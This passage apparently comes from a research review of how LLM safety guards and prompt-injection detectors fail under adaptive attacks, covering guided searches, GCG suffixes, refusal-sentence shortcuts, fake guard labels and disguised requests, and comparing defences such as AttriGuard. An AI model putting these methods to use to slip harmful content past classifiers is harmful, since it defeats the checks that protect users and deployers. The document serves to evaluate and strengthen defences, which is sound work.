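Kang and colleagues also conclude that guards resist attacks better when the risk is more severe. They compared practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, with less strictly regulated ones, such as bias in insurance. Attacks succeeded less often on the prohibited practices, where WildGuard's bypass rate was close to zero. Its average over all the texts about the Act was 31.5%, so its rate on the less regulated practices must have been considerably higher.

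This is useful evidence against relying on a single average, but the conclusion is broader than the test supports. The ranking is based on one law, and a practice's legal status is only a rough guide to its potential harm. On cybersecurity texts, which include requests for malware, the additions got 76.8% of these texts past Aegis Defensive and 91.2% past Granite Guardian. A deployer worried about the worst requests should measure the bypass rate on those requests directly.

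### A guard that its developer retrained against an attack

The Shieldstral results in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* test whether a developer can train a guard to resist a known type of attack. After retraining, fixed attacks had bypass rates below 2%. But a search guided by the guard's score got 47 of 50 requests past it, with at most 300 guard calls for each. The paper also ran a gradient attack on 20 of the 50 requests, which got all 20 past the guard and raised the combined total to 49.

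The larger number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. The paper also tested a fixed list of 684 variants of each of the 50 requests, which was not adjusted in response to the guard's scores, and only 4 requests got past the guard. The guided search got far more past it with fewer than half as many attempts. But the search also used a pool of 500 harmless texts that the list lacked, and every successful variant included one. The feedback and the extra texts probably both helped, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

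A control search had the same budget and the same harmless texts as the full search, but could not use the type of attack that the retraining was meant to stop. The full search had got 47 requests past the guard, and the control got 26 of them past it with harmless text alone. For those 26 requests, the guard has a more general weakness, because well-chosen harmless text near a harmful request can change its verdict. More training against the original attack might not fix this weakness. Only the full search worked on the other 21 requests, which suggests that the retraining had not entirely removed the original weakness.

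The earlier control got no requests past the original guard, but it used only one fixed piece of neutral filler, while the new control used the best of up to 300 harmless texts. With the first of these texts, 3 of the 50 requests got past the retrained guard, and with the best one, 26 did. With the best text against the original guard, 35 got past. The retraining may therefore have helped a little with the general weakness, although with 50 requests the difference could be due to chance.

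All these rates exclude requests that the guard missed before they were altered, and the retrained Shieldstral misses about 53% of unaltered harmful texts. If the bypass rates held for everything it flags, it would let through about 54% of harmful texts under the fixed attacks and about 97% under the guided search. The retraining was designed to preserve the guard's judgement of ordinary texts, so it couldn't have reduced the original misses by much.

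A test can also understate a guard's weakness by relying on published attacks. In a March 2026 test of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, the best published attack succeeded 48% of the time, while a newly found attack using the same amount of computation succeeded 80% of the time.

### Defences that held up

AttriGuard is the most clearly successful defence in the first table. The attacking program received a description of the defence and was told which of the agent's actions AttriGuard had blocked, yet it succeeded in only 4 of 61 cases. The Wilson interval is 3–16%, so the true rate could be more than twice the reported 6.6%, but even 16% is far below the rates for the other defences.

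This result is meaningful because the search beat MELON and PIGuard in most cases. Nasr and colleagues reached higher success rates against both with up to 800 queries, so He and colleagues' version may be somewhat weaker.

AttriGuard also didn't get its low rate by stopping the agent from working. With Gemini 2.5, the agent completed 67% of harmless tasks with AttriGuard and 58% with no defence, though this difference of nine tasks may be chance. With Llama 3.3 70B, it completed 54% with AttriGuard and 60% without. With PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed 35%.

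For this test, He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 cases that AttriGuard was not designed to stop. In these cases, the attack only affected what the agent wrote, or the user had explicitly let outside text decide what the agent should do. An agent told to complete every item on a to-do list, for example, will carry out whatever an attacker adds to the list. If all 62 attacks had succeeded and the 6.6% success rate held for the rest, the overall rate would be about 13%, still the lowest in the study.

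A bigger reason for caution is that the same people designed the defence and the attack, as with most of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later got past. The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) acknowledges that the defence has no proof of robustness. An attack by an independent team would be more informative than a larger budget for the existing search.

Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence that content guards are robust. AttriGuard looks for actions caused by outside text, but when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the harmful aim comes from the user.

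Anthropic's classifiers had the best result within content moderation, since attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in the 1,700 hours of attacks described earlier. This result doesn't fit in the table because the other tests count each request separately.

PromptArmor and WildGuard partly withstood adaptive attacks. The attack success rate against PromptArmor rose only slightly when He and colleagues extended the attack budget, and the agent completed 54% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 58% without any defence. Blocking around 70% of determined attacks with little disruption to ordinary work could be worthwhile for a deployer who mainly wants to stop casual attackers, but it would be a poor basis for calling the system secure.

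### Whether published studies favour defences that break

The defences in these papers are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before reading any outside text, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. CaMeL, one such system, let no attacks through in He and colleagues' fixed tests, but the agent completed only 38% of harmless tasks with it.

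Nasr and colleagues explain why they left such systems out, and the choice was reasonable, since testing an attack where it cannot work reveals little. They also say they aimed to show that current evaluations mislead, not to rank defences. But their finding that all twelve defences were vulnerable can't be used to estimate how many defences in general are vulnerable.

Publication incentives probably add to the bias. A researcher who breaks a well-known guard has a much stronger paper than one who tries for a month and fails, because reviewers can reasonably suspect that the failed attack was poor. Developers have the opposite incentive and tend to publish when their own defence survives. The literature may therefore contain few independent reports of a guard that withstood a serious attack.

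*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* is an encouraging exception because it reports the failure of its own defence. One version of its retrained guard also marked the boundaries of the text with special tokens. The paper preregistered a target for this version, which was that the list of attack variants would get no more than 20% of requests past it. The list got 8% past, but the guided search, which the paper added after seeing a first round of results, succeeded on 68%. The planned tests alone would have shown the guard meeting its target and given readers no sign of the larger problem.

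Selection affects how common such failures appear, but it can't explain the gap for a particular detector. PIGuard had the same weights when the fixed template failed every time and when the search succeeded in 71% of cases. To estimate how many guards have such a gap, researchers would need to choose guards by a neutral rule, such as the ten most downloaded, before attacking any. They would also need to publish every result, including the guards they failed to break and the effort they spent on each.

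## Why high-scoring guards fail against targeted attacks

PIGuard's weights were the same in both tests, so the gap must come from how the attack found its texts, what the detector learned in training, or both. There are six plausible explanations for gaps of this kind, and several can apply to the same guard. They call for different remedies, so a developer who misidentifies the cause may choose a fix that doesn't help.

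### A small miss rate is enough

A guard that wrongly clears one variant in twenty scores well on a sample of variants, but an attacker who can try them all needs only that one. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 guards, plus a general chat model with two moderation prompts, on 100 severely harmful requests, each placed in 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B cleared 10% of the resulting texts on average, but at least one template got through for every request, without anyone adapting the templates to Llama Guard. This fits the formula for repeated attempts, by which 84 independent tries at 10% each have a more than 99.9% chance of at least one success.

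If this were the full explanation, a large unguided sample of variants should do about as well as a guided search. Against the retrained version of Shieldstral, the unguided sample did far worse, though the guided search also had extra harmless texts to work with.

The failure of MD-Judge, an open guard built on Mistral 7B, is harder to explain this way. It flagged all 8,400 of the harmful template texts, so the collection contained no misses for an attacker to find. But when Bassani and Sanchez ran the gradient attack GCG on the guard, four added tokens got all 100 requests past it. The attack succeeded with a kind of text that the collection didn't include.

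### Benchmark attacks target other models

A jailbreak usually enters a public collection because it worked on some chat model, which is little evidence of where a particular guard is weak. GCG allows a fairly direct comparison between stored and targeted attacks. In Min and colleagues' test, 3 out of 100 stored GCG prompts got past Llama Guard 3. When Bassani and Sanchez ran GCG against Llama Guard 3 8B itself, adding one token got 54 of 100 requests past the guard, and adding four got all 100 past it. The two tests used different requests, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 100%.

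The result is a little surprising, because Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on language models were unreliable. A guard may be easier to attack than a chat model because the attack only has to change the verdict, which is one word of output.

Selection can also keep whole types of attack out of a collection. *WARD* (2026), a paper about guards for web-browsing AI agents, took malicious content and added text that imitates a guard's output and carries a false label. The recall of existing guards dropped sharply. Such text targets the guard's decision and gives a chat model no particular reason to comply, so a collection of successful jailbreaks would be unlikely to contain it.

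This explanation would be much weaker if attacks made for one model generally worked on others, as hand-written jailbreaks often do. People wrote many of the 84 templates to get past ChatGPT, yet for nine of the 15 models that Bassani and Sanchez tested, each request got through with at least one template. Selection therefore seems to matter much more for computed strings than for jailbreaks in ordinary language.

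### Wording that training has linked to safety

A guard trained on labelled examples can learn any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to harm. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces one shortcut from the training data to the failure. Of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. A guard could learn from these labels to treat any reply with refusal wording as harmless, including one that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful content.

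In one test, researchers added a one-sentence refusal to the start of 282 harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard had flagged 190 of the original replies. At least one of three refusal sentences reversed the verdict on about 106 of these, a bypass rate of 56% among flagged replies and 38% among all 282. Three neutral sentences in the same position reversed only 2 verdicts. The effect was also stronger when more of the refusal sentence was included.

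Two NVIDIA guards trained on data with more varied safe replies did much better. Refusal sentences reversed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9% of the harmful replies, and neutral sentences reversed nearly as many (5.3% and 3.6%). This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found a similar bias in language models that judge which of two texts is safer. When the texts were otherwise identical, many judges favoured the one with an apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so nearly every time. GPT-4 Turbo is a general chat model, so unbalanced guard datasets are probably not the only cause.

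Single words seem to affect guards less than whole sentences do. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) identified the words most typical of safe prompts in the training data of two guards, NVIDIA's NemoGuard and WildGuard. For WildGuard, these were mainly question words. Adding such words to 683 harmful prompts raised the number NemoGuard missed from about 40 to 135, and the number WildGuard missed from about 5 to 20. Both guards still caught most of the prompts.

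Detectors that read a chat model's internal activations have the same weakness. Fomin found that 28% to 44% of their most influential features depended on particular training datasets. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of similar detectors fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the tests removed giveaway words. That is far worse than chance, so the remaining words must have misled the detectors.

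Guards can also learn the format of a known jailbreak. DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction. Bassani and Sanchez tried five versions of it on Granite Guardian 3 2B, which flagged every harmful request, but also every harmless request in the same wrapping. They then reworded the template but kept its logic, and at least one reworded version got 98 of the 100 harmful requests past the guard. They say the rewording made the attack more effective against every guard, but in their results its success rate against Llama Guard 2 fell from 90% to 81%.

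If a guard had no such shortcuts and still failed against a targeted search, that would be evidence of another cause. The two NVIDIA guards would be good candidates for that test because their low rates show that they lack this one shortcut, though they may have others. Feng and colleagues didn't run a search against them.

### What a guard's confidence adds

A guard's score ought to reflect how likely its verdict is to be right. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked this for nine guards using the expected calibration error. They sorted N verdicts into bins Bₘ by confidence, compared the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence, and averaged the gaps:

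$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The guards were mostly overconfident on ordinary benchmarks. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, and no guard had an average error below 10%.

On jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. That F1 means at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from texts on which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. If both figures are sound, the guard flagged many of these jailbreaks by a fairly thin margin. F1 counts a jailbreak scored 0.55 the same as one scored 0.99, but an attacker has much less work to do to get the first past the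 guard.

Poor calibration doesn't by itself let attacks through. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies that Liu and colleagues tested, softens all of a guard's scores without moving any of them across a threshold of 0.5, so the guard would be better calibrated but just as easy to beat. All nine guards date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### The cost of a lower threshold

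Lowering a guard's threshold to catch a successful attack works only if the attacker's texts score higher than harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues observe that many of the texts that beat the four detectors they tested neither looked harmful nor clearly tried to override the user's instructions. One read like a routine office note about a company's rules for rescheduling meetings. A detector that isn't given the user's request can't flag such a note without also flagging a great many ordinary ones.

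The argument is stronger for prompt injection than for harmful requests. A valid variant of a harmful request still asks for something harmful, so a person who knows the policy can tell it apart from a harmless request. A better guard could in principle do the same, but current guards often can't. When Bassani and Sanchez replaced one letter in each important word, Granite Guardian 3 2B still flagged every harmful request, but the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from 3% to 62%.

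Tasawong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried to make WildGuard rely less on alarming words. They ran the guard on a shuffled copy of each prompt, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning, and subtracted the result from the guard's original output. At full strength, this correction raised average precision over six test sets from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Alarming words often signal real harm, so a guard that ignores them misses some harmful prompts it would otherwise have caught.

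A repair that closed a gap without blocking more harmless texts would show that this limit isn't always binding. Feng and colleagues came close by switching off about 9% of the internal components they examined in WildGuard, chosen for their link to the refusal shortcut. The share of harmful replies that WildGuard cleared because of a refusal sentence fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, while F1 rose slightly, from 75.9% to 76.3%. The F1 and recall figures imply that false positives rose from 29 to 47 out of 1,406 harmless replies (2.1% to 3.3%). That increase would be reasonable for most deployers, given the size of the gap it closed. But they tested the repaired guard with the same three refusal sentences as before, so the results don't show how it would do against someone looking for a new weakness.

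### Texts that the guard can't read

Guards are usually smaller than the chat models they protect. If the chat model can understand a disguised request and the guard can't, the disguise alone is enough to get the request past the guard. This explanation fits well with the requests that Zhang and colleagues disguised as code or formal logic, since WildGuard caught nearly all of them once it received them in plain text.

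Bassani and Sanchez found something similar with requests in Morse code. Granite Guardian 3 8B cleared all of them and the 2B version flagged all of them, so neither could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They didn't check whether any chat model could read the same texts, so the result doesn't measure a gap between guard and chat model.

If limited ability were the main problem, larger guards should hold up better. They did somewhat better against the refusal shortcut. In the three families where Feng and colleagues tested two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was on average 6 to 7.5 points higher. But Bassani and Sanchez's results show that size made little difference against GCG aimed at the guard itself.

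| Guard family and sizes | Smaller guard: cleared after one token, four tokens | Larger guard: cleared after one token, four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 (2B, 8B) | 41%, 100% | 32%, 97% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B, 8B) | 8%, 93% | 13%, 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | 44%, 100% | 54%, 100% |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | 53%, 93% | 61%, 97% |

With one added token, the larger guard did worse in three of the four families. Mistral 7B, the general chat model in the study, provides even stronger evidence against this explanation. When it acted as a guard, adding four tokens got 100% of the requests past it with one moderation prompt and 86% with the other. If a system used Mistral both to answer and to guard, the guard would be as capable as the model it protected, and the attack on the guard would still work. Limited ability is therefore a good explanation for why guards miss disguised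 requests, but a poor one for why added strings work. All these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger guards.

### A target that stays the same

An open guard's weights don't change after publication, but attackers can keep testing it and sharing what works. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will always differ from the examples a developer trained on, and that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their judgement deserves some weight because they have broken many defences, but they didn't measure the effect of keeping a guard fixed.

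Ming and colleagues' guard improved on each new threat after retraining, which is consistent with a fixed guard falling behind new threats. But they tested each version on stored texts, so no attacker could respond to the update. A better test would give the same attackers two copies of a guard, one frozen and one that the developer keeps updating. If the attackers broke both copies equally fast, freezing the weights would not be the problem.

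There is some reason to doubt that guards fail mainly because they are fixed targets. A fixed target explains why a jailbreak stays useful once found, and why an open guard probably gets easier to beat over time, but it doesn't explain why a new guard fails against its first serious search. When searches by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, they typically did so within about a hundred queries, which is far too few for the age of the defence to matter much.

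### Whether leaderboard rank predicts adaptive robustness

Scores on fixed sets could still rank guards correctly even if they are too optimistic. We can check this with the results from Bassani and Sanchez, which cover 15 models on the same harmful requests, both in stored templates and under a GCG attack aimed at each model. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from their published rates. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

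| Ranking on the stored templates | Agreement with ranking under a one-token attack | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| By share of harmful texts cleared | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| By F1 | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

A guard's miss rate on stored templates predicted its performance against the weakest attack fairly well, but was a poor predictor for the strongest. F1 scores didn't predict performance against either attack. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest F1 of the 15 models, about 91%, yet adding one token got 54 of 100 requests past it. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B had one of the lowest F1 scores, about 70%, and the same attack got only 8 requests past it.

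False positives explain much of the difference between the two rows. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B flagged 85% of the harmless requests in the templates, which severely lowered its F1. A guard that flags so much is also likely to be harder to push towards a safe verdict, at least with a single token. Ranking by miss rate favors such a guard, and so does the attack, which used no harmless texts. Because the guards' false positive rates differed so much, even the 0.62 is hard to interpret.

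The sample of 15 models is also small, and the models come from a handful of families. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.21 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.35 to 0.66. Under the four-token attack, every model cleared between 81% and 100% of the requests, which leaves little difference to rank them by. GCG is only one kind of attack, and a search that rewrites requests in ordinary language might produce a different ranking.

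Other comparisons also give little support for using leaderboards to predict robustness. Across the nine guards that Feng and colleagues tested, those with a higher F1 on the unaltered replies were, if anything, slightly easier to fool with a refusal sentence (a correlation of 0.17), but the test used only three fixed sentences and so was not an adaptive attack. In the paired results described earlier, Granite Guardian 5B (on finance texts) and MELON both did much worse under attack than rivals with similar or worse scores on fixed test sets.

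None of these studies settles the question. That would take a study that runs several kinds of search on the same requests, at matched false positive rates, and tests many more guards. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study would need about 50 independent guards to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Kang and colleagues' large comparison had only 19.
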